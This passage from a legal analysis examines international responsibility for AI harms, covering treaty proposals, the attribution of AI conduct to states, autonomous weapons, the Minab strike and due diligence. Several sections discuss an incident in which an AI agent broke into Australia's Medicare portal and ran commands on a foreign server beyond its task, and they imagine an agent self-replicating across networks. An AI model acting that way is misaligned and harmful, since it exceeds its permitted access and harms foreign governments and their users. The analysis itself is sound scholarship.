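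Article XI does not list compensation among its remedies. This makes sense for a disaster that leaves no one to claim it, but it does not provide for the smaller accidents that have actually happened. Existing models could keep running, so an agent could still break into a foreign health portal without any breach of the training limits. Australia would then have to rely on general law, as it does now.

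### Proposals for an agency

Other proposals would set up an institution and let it work out many of the rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies used them. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, soon supported an agency on the same model, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Neither the OpenAI group nor Guterres said what should happen to a state that broke the rules, or who should compensate the victims. The 2023 paper went further and offered a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

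China made its own proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang used a conference speech in Shanghai to call for a world AI cooperation organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) describes China as the first major power to formally propose such an institution. Li presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and keep AI from becoming the preserve of a few countries and companies. He announced no limits on AI development, so inspectors would have had nothing to check, and he proposed no penalties or liability.

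In the Völkerrechtsblog essay's design, states would first sign a general convention and then add protocols as they reached agreement, starting with safety standards for high-risk uses. Expert committees would draft the standards, and the organisation would monitor compliance, collect incident reports and settle disputes. Rich members would pay into a fund for sharing technology, and poorer ones could use a common pool of computing power. These benefits resemble the bargain in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they would give states a reason to join beyond fear of AI.

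The essay takes a gentler enforcement method from civil aviation, where a government that departs from an international standard only has to notify the aviation organisation of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog credits this rule with near-universal adoption of the standards. However, governments have their own reasons to conform, because airlines want to land in other countries. An AI developer that sells its models online faces less such pressure.

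On liability, the essay mentions the International Space Station, whose partners have agreed not to claim against each other for damage. That rule is sensible for a joint project in which everyone takes similar risks, but it would be a poor one for states that host no developers and could only be victims. The proposed organisation would cover only civilian AI, leaving military systems to separate treaties. Governments would find this easier to accept, but a state could then avoid inspection by moving its most dangerous training into a military laboratory.

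### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, so the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about the systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

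The incident channel is the most concrete result. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that it would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel is also open only to two countries, so after another incident like the Medicare breach, Australia would still depend on the company to tell it.

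Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of this agreement is unclear because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major military actions". A treaty would have to specify which of these it covers and include some way to verify that humans are involved in decisions made inside a command centre.

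The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts among the threats to the détente. An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would require the two countries to show each other where all their large groups of chips are, while the United States is currently trying to stop China from getting such chips.

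Two United Nations efforts include more countries but have no inspectors. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can bind a state. But the dialogue gives every country a seat. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations report which found that seven rich countries belonged to all of the most prominent AI governance initiatives and more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

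The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, and to provide remedies in domestic law when AI violates human rights. But it excludes national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. It also sets no limit on how capable a system may become, so a state could comply fully and still host the training run that Scher and colleagues fear.

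### Doubts about a treaty

Some scholars doubt that a general AI treaty is possible or even desirable. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI may be too widespread for treaties to regulate as a whole, and that states should instead deal with separate problems, starting with armed conflict, because they agree more easily when there is less to bargain over. The Shenzhen talks partly support this, since Trump rejected global rules but was willing to agree on human involvement in military decisions.

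Supporters of a treaty can answer that extinction is a separate problem too, and that a limit on very large training runs would not affect most uses of AI. This is a fair reply for the training limit, but the ban on research is harder to call narrow, since it would apply to much of the ordinary work of computer scientists and chip designers.

Chesterman sees a different difficulty in the shift of power over AI from governments to companies. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that a Stanford index tracked. Outside the European Union, governments hesitate to pass new laws because they fear losing business to other countries. A treaty binds only states, so it will achieve little if states cannot or will not control their companies.

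Scher and colleagues point to treaties that governments have applied to private industry through domestic law. Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A treaty can also ease the fear of losing business, because competitors abroad have to accept the same limits. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their examples show that governments can regulate an industry once they decide to, but part of Chesterman's point is that they may not want to.

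*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but offers much less argument that a treaty is the best remedy or that states must conclude one now. Scher and colleagues address both questions. They reject waiting because nobody can tell in advance which training run will be dangerous, and because chips will be harder to track as they spread. They reject relying on better defences because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be too hard to stop.

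They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The Washington incident channel could be an early step. They think older treaties show that states can set up inspections and limits like these, but not that such measures will work for AI.

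## When an AI system's conduct counts as the act of a state

Until states conclude a treaty of that kind, a state harmed by a foreign AI system has to rely on the ordinary rules of attribution in Articles 4 to 11 of the 2001 Articles. The International Law Commission wrote these rules with people in mind and did not mention machines, so attribution usually depends on who was using the AI system and on whose behalf.

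### Officials and companies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whether the organ is a parliament, a court or a village police station. If a tax office uses AI to freeze a foreign investor's accounts in breach of a treaty, the freeze is the state's act, even if a private company built the software.

Under Article 4, each state's own law partly determines what its organs are, so a state might try to make an AI system one of them. In September 2025, Albania announced that an AI system called Diella would be its minister for public procurement. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee has argued that the words "organ" and "entity" could cover an AI system with delegated authority. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) rejects this reading because the Articles presuppose throughout that people make up these bodies. The dispute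 matters little in practice as long as officials decide to use the system and set its powers. The Albanian decree, for instance, made the prime minister responsible for how Diella works.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include private guards in prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Their conduct counts as the state's only when they are using that authority. If a statute let an AI company decide visa applications, a wrongful refusal by its system would be an act of the state, but a defamatory answer from the same company's public chatbot would not. Selling software to the government does not give a company such powers. But if Congress authorised AI companies to break into foreign criminals' servers, the break-ins would be acts of the United States, probably even when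 a company broke into the wrong server.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, and of bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders, provided that they were acting in their official capacity. In the *Youmans* arbitration of 1926, the arbitrators held Mexico responsible after soldiers sent to protect three Americans from a mob joined in the attack. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility for its intelligence officers giving an AI agent access to foreign hospitals' systems by proving that it had forbidden them to do so. The case is harder if the officers followed their orders but the agent disobeyed its instructions, because Article 7 covers disobedience by people and institutions.

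### Instructions, control and later approval

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as the state's if they were acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. For example, if an intelligence service tells a company to have its AI agent copy files from a foreign ministry, the copying is an act of the state. Control is harder to define than instructions, and international courts have disagreed about how much is necessary.

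In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had armed, trained and paid to fight the Nicaraguan government. The Court assumed that the United States had also helped choose targets and plan operations. It still declined to attribute the contras' abuses of civilians to the United States, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was responsible for its own acts, including supporting the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

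The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict. In *Tadić* (1999), it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised military group. Besides supplying money and weapons, the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, but it need not direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the chamber still required specific instructions or public approval after the event.

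In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice kept its effective control test. The Court said that overall control might be suitable for classifying a war, but would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own. A claimant has to prove that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. Bosnia could not prove this, and the Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia.

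The choice of test could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a government gives a militia money, computing power and an AI agent that can break into banks, and helps it plan its activities in general. The militia then chooses a foreign bank and empties its accounts. The theft could be the government's act under the *Tadić* test, but under the *Nicaragua* test it is only if the government ordered or controlled that theft. Capable agents make it easier for governments to stay below the *Nicaragua* threshold, because a militia that has one no longer needs foreign officers to plan each attack. This is a reasonable argument for a looser test, but the stricter one remains the better statement of current law.

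Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The Commission's commentary explains that mere support or endorsement is not enough. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and declared that it would continue until the United States met certain demands, and the Court held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

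### Why the Medicare intrusion was probably not an American act

On the known facts, the Medicare intrusion meets none of these tests. No law had given OpenAI public powers over foreign computer systems, and no published evidence suggests that American officials ordered the intrusion or later adopted it. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), an essay by Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, treats the recent incidents as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, but warns that similar ones may soon arise between states.

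A contract could change the analysis, depending on what the company had agreed to do. Suppose the American health department had hired OpenAI to collect figures on other countries' spending on medicines, and the agent had then behaved exactly as it did. The department would have told the company to collect the figures, but not to break into a server. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally take the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. This would be a close case. Australia could argue that the break-in was incidental, because the agent was still looking for the figures. The United States could answer that nobody expects a search for public statistics to involve running commands on a foreign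 server.

If the department's own staff had been running the agent, they would have been acting as a state organ, and Australia would not have to show that anyone had instructed or controlled the break-in. So the same mistake by the same model may be an act of the state when an official runs the software and a private act when a contractor does. As governments run more agents themselves, more accidents will be acts of a state.

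An instruction to obtain non-public data by any available means would make attribution easy, but a government stake in OpenAI would not. The Commission considers that a state does not become responsible for a company's conduct merely by owning the company, even if it owns all the shares. The state would have to use its position to direct the conduct in question. A government official on the board who voted for a yearly research budget would not have directed the intrusion, but an official who told the researchers to run the agent against government websites abroad might have done so.

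If American officials had learned of the intrusion while the agent still had access, and had told OpenAI to keep that access open for intelligence purposes, the United States would have adopted the continuing intrusion, much as Iran adopted the occupation of the embassy. The order would also be an instruction under Article 8. A later statement defending the company would not be enough to count as adoption.

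### Weapons that select their own targets

Armed forces are state organs, so their use of AI should be simple to attribute to the state. Some lawyers have doubted this for weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. They question whose conduct there is to attribute if no soldier chose the target.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, takes the problem seriously. She starts from the Commission's statement that a state can act only through human beings, and infers that a human act or omission must have helped to cause the breach. She then considers four kinds of system:

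- A soldier uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the scene. The soldier's own conduct leads to the outcome, and the state is responsible for it.
- An air defence system fires automatically at incoming threats. Its operator has a few moments to intervene and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin looks instead to the people who decided to activate the system and set its limits.
- Software recommends targets, and an operator approves them. The approval may be superficial if the operator cannot really check the recommendation. In that case, the relevant conduct is again the decision to adopt the system.
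- A future system behaves so independently that its link to any human decision is too weak. Boutin suggests that the system itself could count as acting under the state's control under Article 8, though she dislikes the implication that a machine is an independent agent.

She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. As machines take over more of the work, the relevant human conduct moves from the operator to commanders, ministers and developers in state service.

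Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result by looking at the commander's conduct. The law of war binds those who plan or decide on an attack, and a commander who uses a weapon without being able to foresee that it will hit only lawful targets has already broken that law. Because the commander is a state organ, the state is responsible for that breach. Pacholska worries, however, that this could be unfair to a commander whose weapon had passed every test and then failed in ordinary conditions. For fully autonomous weapons, which do not yet exist, she proposes treating the machine as an "agent" of the state. She notes that the International Court of Justice once defined an agent very broadly, as any person through whom an organisation acts, but she is clear that her proposal would be new law.

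Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks that Boutin's difficulty comes from a mistake about attribution. Roberto Ago, who shaped the Commission's rules, wrote that attributing an act to a state has nothing to do with natural causality, and the Commission agreed. Soldiers' conduct is the state's because they perform a state function, not because anyone has traced a causal chain from their decisions to the harm. When an army attacks with an autonomous weapon, the attack is the army's act, and the weapon is a tool. Gaeta also notes an inconsistency in Boutin's four cases. If the decision to deploy a system is enough of a link for an air defence gun, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for a more capable machine.

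The strongest evidence for the opposing view is the wording of the Articles, which refer to persons, groups of persons and entities made up of persons. Boutin, Pacholska and Gupta all accept that only human conduct counts under the present rules. Gupta adds that Article 7 does not cover a machine's unauthorised acts, since it extends responsibility only to those of the commander. He also finds no basis in existing law for treating a machine as a state agent.

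These points defeat the proposal to treat machines as organs or agents, at least for now. They are much weaker against Gaeta's argument, which requires only that a human used the weapon. An army could hardly deny that laying a landmine was its act, even if the mine explodes years later with no soldier present. Even Verfassungsblog's essay concludes that the current rules are sufficient for today's systems. The objection is stronger for an AI agent that an intelligence service releases into foreign networks with a vague goal. After months of copying itself from server to server, the agent might be doing something unrelated to its original task. Gaeta's approach would probably still attribute its conduct to the state, because officials released it to perform a state function, but no court has considered such a case.

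Pacholska and Gaeta also disagree about which act is the wrongful one, and the answer could decide a claim. Pacholska argues that it is the commander's decision to use the weapon, so a careful decision may not be wrongful even if the weapon then kills civilians. Gaeta's view, that it is the attack itself, is better for victims because the state cannot defend itself just by showing that the decision was careful.

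Governments have mostly agreed with the general conclusion in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2022, the group of government experts stated that every wrongful act of a state entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons. The statement leaves open when a machine's conduct is an act of the state. In 2024, a separate summit on military AI produced a document stating that responsibility can "never be transferred to machines".

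The talks have made less progress towards a treaty. In 2019, the experts adopted 11 guiding principles but could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Their current mandate is to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it will be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states still had none late that year. The consensus rule lets a single government block one.

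### Breaches that nobody intended

A state is responsible for an AI system's conduct only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. An AI system might enter a foreign network without anyone in the government that runs it wanting this or knowing about it. Van Benthem's essay gives the example of a model that a state uses to defend itself, which mounts an operation against another state's systems without being told to. She asks whether a state can breach the duty to respect sovereignty without intending to.

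There is a good case that a state can violate another state's sovereignty without intending to. In 2010, Nicaraguan forces occupied land near the mouth of the San Juan River that Nicaragua believed to be its own, and an official in charge cited Google Maps. The International Court of Justice found in 2015 that the land belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. Nicaragua's belief about the border made no difference. Canada likewise treated the fall of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 as a violation of its sovereignty, though the Soviet Union had not meant the satellite to land there.

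An unplanned intrusion into a computer is less clear, because states disagree about what sovereignty protects online, and the United Kingdom has denied that there is a separate rule. EJIL: Talk! cites the Tallinn Manual for two ways of violating sovereignty, by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. The manual's experts agreed that a cyber operation could infringe territorial integrity if it caused physical damage or made equipment stop working, but they disagreed about lesser effects. If a government's own agent had done what OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal, the victim would have a weak claim based on territorial integrity, since nothing broke. To claim interference with governmental functions, it would have to show that writing a test file to a statistics server interfered with the work of government. The case would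 be much stronger if a similar intrusion stopped the government from paying medical benefits.

Unintended attacks raise the separate question of whether a mistake can excuse the use of force. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States maintained that the crew had acted in self-defence. In 1996, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal responsibility.

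The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which suggests that an attack must really have occurred. The International Court of Justice also called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" in *Oil Platforms* (2003). Milanovic (2020), in *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, found that several governments seemed to accept the American position on the airliner. He tentatively favoured excusing honest and reasonable mistakes when a state must react on the spot.

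That excuse is hard to apply to automated defences, because a machine that misidentifies an airliner as a fighter has no honest belief. A tribunal would instead have to examine the decisions of the people who tested the system and put it in automatic mode. They may have made those decisions months earlier, with plenty of time to think. The state could still argue that the decisions were reasonable, but it could not claim that it had only seconds to make them.

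Different rules apply to a mistake about a target once a war has begun. Pacholska imagines a military base that uses an AI system to detect intruders. Villagers fleeing a massacre approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to confirm the system's detection. They wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander orders the guns to fire. In the other, the system fires by itself.

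Pacholska argues that the commander in the first version may not have violated the ban on attacking civilians, if no other precaution was possible. She cites a 2005 ruling on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a 2017 judgment of the English High Court, and official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, all of which seem to require some intent. She admits that this support is modest. Gaeta disagrees and argues that even an honest and reasonable mistake does not affect whether a state has broken the ban. Pacholska finds a clear breach in the second version, because nobody made the checks that were possible. On either view, a mistake does not excuse a state if the attack was careless.

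A government might plead force majeure on the ground that nobody could have predicted its AI system's behaviour. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon as force majeure, but not a failure in its design. Most strange behaviour by AI models is closer to a design failure, because no part has broken and the model is doing what its training led it to do in a situation its developers did not anticipate.

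The other conditions for force majeure are also hard to meet. The tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration (1990) held that the plea requires absolute and material impossibility, so great difficulty is not enough. A government that deploys a system known to be unpredictable also seems to assume the risk, which would bar the plea. Gaeta doubts that the plea could easily succeed. It would be more convincing if an enemy had hijacked a well-protected military drone, because the state would then really have lost control.

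Gupta thinks a state accused only of failing to prevent harm by a rogue system could probably rely on the argument from unpredictability, provided it had some regulation in place. But a government that made reasonable efforts has not breached a duty of care, so it needs no defence.

### The school in Minab

An American strike in Iran has raised these questions in practice. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

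The mission reported in September that two American cruise missiles had struck the school. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. The findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would apply.

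The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the American government has not directly accepted responsibility. The head of US Central Command acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, according to the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published that inquiry by 26 November.

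The known details of AI's role come from anonymous sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the American military, included it among its recommended targets. They also said that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the final decision.

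Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with much of Bloomberg's account. If the records were wrong, Maven may have worked as its makers intended and still recommended a school as a target.

If American forces fired the missiles, the attack was an act of the United States under Article 4, whether the error lay in the software, the records or the judgement of the officers who approved the target. Because officers approved the target, the case does not raise the doubts about fully autonomous weapons. A defect in Maven might give the American government a complaint against Palantir, but it would not be a defence to a claim by Iran.

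The competing accounts could matter more to whether there was a breach. If a tribunal accepted that honest and reasonable mistakes are not violations, the United States would want to show that its officers had good grounds to believe the school was a military site and had taken every feasible precaution. Bloomberg's account, if correct, would weaken that case, because using old records, rushing the lists and working without specialists are failures to check. On Gaeta's view, the tribunal would not need to decide whether the mistake was honest and reasonable.

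A state that blames the software could also draw attention to how its military bought and tested it. Boutin argues that a state must make sure an AI system can comply with the law of war before using it, and must seek the information it needs from the seller. A state could therefore be in breach before anyone fires a weapon. Part of this duty comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though it has its own policy of reviewing weapons. Boutin also has to argue that Article 36 extends to software that only recommends targets.

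### Supplying AI to another state

A state that supplies AI for another state's war may share some of the responsibility. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another in a wrongful act is responsible only for its assistance, and only if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if it committed it itself. The Commission wrote in its commentary that the aid must be intended to facilitate the wrongful act and must actually do so, which makes the rule hard to apply to ordinary exports.

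Boutin gives the example of a coalition in which one state's AI system suggests targets and a partner is supposed to verify them. If the partner attacks without proper checks, the supplying state is not responsible at first. It becomes responsible if it learns what is happening, perhaps because the same kind of mistake recurs, and continues to send targets. This seems a sensible threshold, though it gives the supplier a reason not to ask how the partner uses its suggestions.

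Two treaty rules limit how far a state can rely on ignorance. Under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states must "ensure respect" for the law of war. Boutin reads this duty as covering other states' conduct, and as applying to a supplier that should have known of the violations. The Arms Trade Treaty prohibits a state from authorising exports that it knows will serve to commit war crimes, and requires it to assess the risk of serious violations before authorising other exports. Boutin thinks the treaty arguably covers AI for use in weapons, as a component, but the United States and Russia are not parties to it.

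All these rules concern what a government does. When a private company sells a targeting system abroad, the sale is not an act of the state, but granting an export licence for it is. A government that renewed the licence after credible reports of attacks on civilians would have trouble denying that it knew about them. If a foreign army downloads an open-weight model, the developer's government has not authorised the transfer and may never learn of it, so Article 16 does not help the victims.

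## How much care a state owes over AI developed on its territory

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm even when the harmful act was not its own. In 2007, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia but held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide. The government in Belgrade had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, should have been aware of the danger, and did nothing. The Court had similarly held Iran responsible for not protecting the American embassy in Tehran because Iran knew of the danger and could have acted, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

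Most claims over privately developed AI, including any Australian claim over the Medicare breach, would have to take this form, and their outcome would depend on what due diligence required of the host state.

### What a claimant has to show

A claim of this kind has four elements: there was a risk of significant harm to another state, the host state knew or should have known of the risk, it had some power over the source of the harm, and it failed to take reasonable measures.

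All four appeared in one of the earliest disputes over due diligence. *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings's outline for the International Law Commission, traces the duty to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and the protection of foreigners. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship for the Confederacy although Britain was neutral. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it sailed before officials detained it. The ship, renamed the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had not used due diligence. They rejected the defence that British law gave ministers too little power to act, and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage by the *Alabama* and other ships.

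The shipyard resembles an AI developer in that it was a private company whose dangerous product did its damage elsewhere. But the Americans had warned Britain about the ship, and few governments will receive such a specific warning about an AI system before it causes harm. Without one, a claimant has to show that the state should have known of the danger. UNIDIR notes that under *Corfu Channel* the presence of a harmful activity on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it.

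The Court explained in the Serbian case that the duty concerns effort, since no state can promise to succeed "whatever the circumstances". It also said that a state that did nothing cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, although such proof may affect whether it owes compensation.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The Court gave its fullest account of due diligence in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges were unanimous in their formal conclusions. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law.

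The Court held that a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant in making them work. Its rules must cover private operators as well as public ones, and it must monitor whether they comply. How much vigilance a state owes depends on several factors:

- The likelier and more serious the possible harm, the more care the state must take.
- A state must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and new findings can raise the standard.
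- It should use protective technology that is readily available, though the cost matters.
- International standards help to define reasonable care even when they are not binding.
- A rich state with strong institutions must do more than a poor one. Lack of resources may excuse a state that could not obtain or act on scientific information, but it does not give any state a general exemption.

For climate change, the Court called the resulting standard "stringent".

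Due diligence also includes procedural duties. A state must assess the environmental risks of proposed activities that may cause significant cross-border harm. Each state decides in its own law what an assessment must contain. For greenhouse gases, the Court accepted general procedures covering many activities at once, but thought that particularly significant projects should also have their own assessments. A state must notify and consult other states when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and their involvement is needed to work out how to prevent it.

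The opinion may also have changed the point at which a state breaches its duty. Legal scholar Jutta Brunnée notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm. In 2025, the Court said that a failure to protect the climate may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". This is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of Article 14 of the 2001 Articles, and with the Court's own statement in 2007 that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the newer approach applied to AI, other states could demand that the host state correct careless supervision before an accident, but they would still need to show harm to obtain compensation.

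The Court added that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so a state may complain without having suffered special injury. It is unclear whether the same is true of AI. In July 2026, the International Law Commission made duties owed to the whole international community a separate topic of study.

### How much of the opinion applies to AI

The Court took much of its general account of due diligence from earlier cases on other subjects. It drew the rule that due diligence concerns effort from the genocide judgment, and the requirement to enforce rules against private operators from *Pulp Mills*. It based the link between a state's wealth and the care it owes partly on the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities in general. There is a good case for applying these points to AI, at least where it threatens physical harm.

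The stringent standard is harder to transfer to AI. The Court adopted it because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". For this it relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose main findings governments approve line by line. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The United Nations has appointed a panel of AI experts, but the IPCC had been reporting for 35 years when the Court relied on it. The IPCC also takes five to seven years to complete each round of reports, and an AI assessment that took that long would describe systems hardly anyone still used.

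A claimant could reply that the standard rises with the seriousness of the harm as well as its probability. The Court also accepted that a state fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", a test the law of the sea tribunal's chamber had used in 2011. These points support requiring real precautions against a severe AI accident, even one that experts consider unlikely. They do not settle which precautions a court should require when experts disagree about what would work.

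The Court also used the climate treaties as a benchmark for states' customary duties. It said that a state that complies with the treaties fully and in good faith probably meets most of those duties. A state outside the treaties must either cooperate in an equivalent way or show that its policies are adequate. No AI treaty sets specific limits that could serve as a similar benchmark, so neither a careful government defending its conduct nor an injured state trying to show what another state failed to do can rely on one.

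AI claims would be simpler than climate claims in one respect. Every country contributes to climate change, so the Court had to explain why each was still responsible for its own share. An intrusion by one company's AI agent is more like the fumes from the Trail smelter, which came from a single source.

### The dispute over cyberspace

Many AI incidents will take place on computer networks, where governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that no state should knowingly let others use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information technology. According to UNIDIR, a second group that explained the norm in 2021 thought a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take all appropriate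 and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it does not have to monitor everything that happens on its networks.

The norm suits ordinary hacking better than accidents with AI agents. It refers to internationally wrongful acts, which normally only states can commit. The 2021 group extended it to "non-State actors", but did not explain how a private company's accident could be wrongful under international law. The group also expected the victim to notice an attack first and warn the state it came from. In the Medicare case, the developer found out first, and Australia could not have sent a warning about an intrusion it had not detected.

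*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) sets out the disagreement about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a general legal duty or only a norm describing what other states expect. If it is a legal duty, a state injured by a breach may demand reparation and, as a last resort, take countermeasures. If it is only a norm, the injured state can complain but has no legal remedy.

Japan, Costa Rica, Estonia and several other European governments treat the duty of due diligence as binding. The African Union, which has 55 members, also described it as an obligation in a 2024 common position. The United States and the United Kingdom are sceptical, and *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) counts Canada among the sceptics too.

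More states now accept a binding duty, but a customary rule needs general practice as well as statements, and some scholars still find too little practice. Sceptical states could also claim that they are not bound because they are persistent objectors, states that opposed a rule while it was forming. These objections seriously weaken any claim against the United States based on cyber due diligence alone. They would matter less if an AI agent caused physical damage, because the older no-harm rule covers such damage and the United States relied on that principle against Canada in the Trail Smelter case.

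### A duty to monitor

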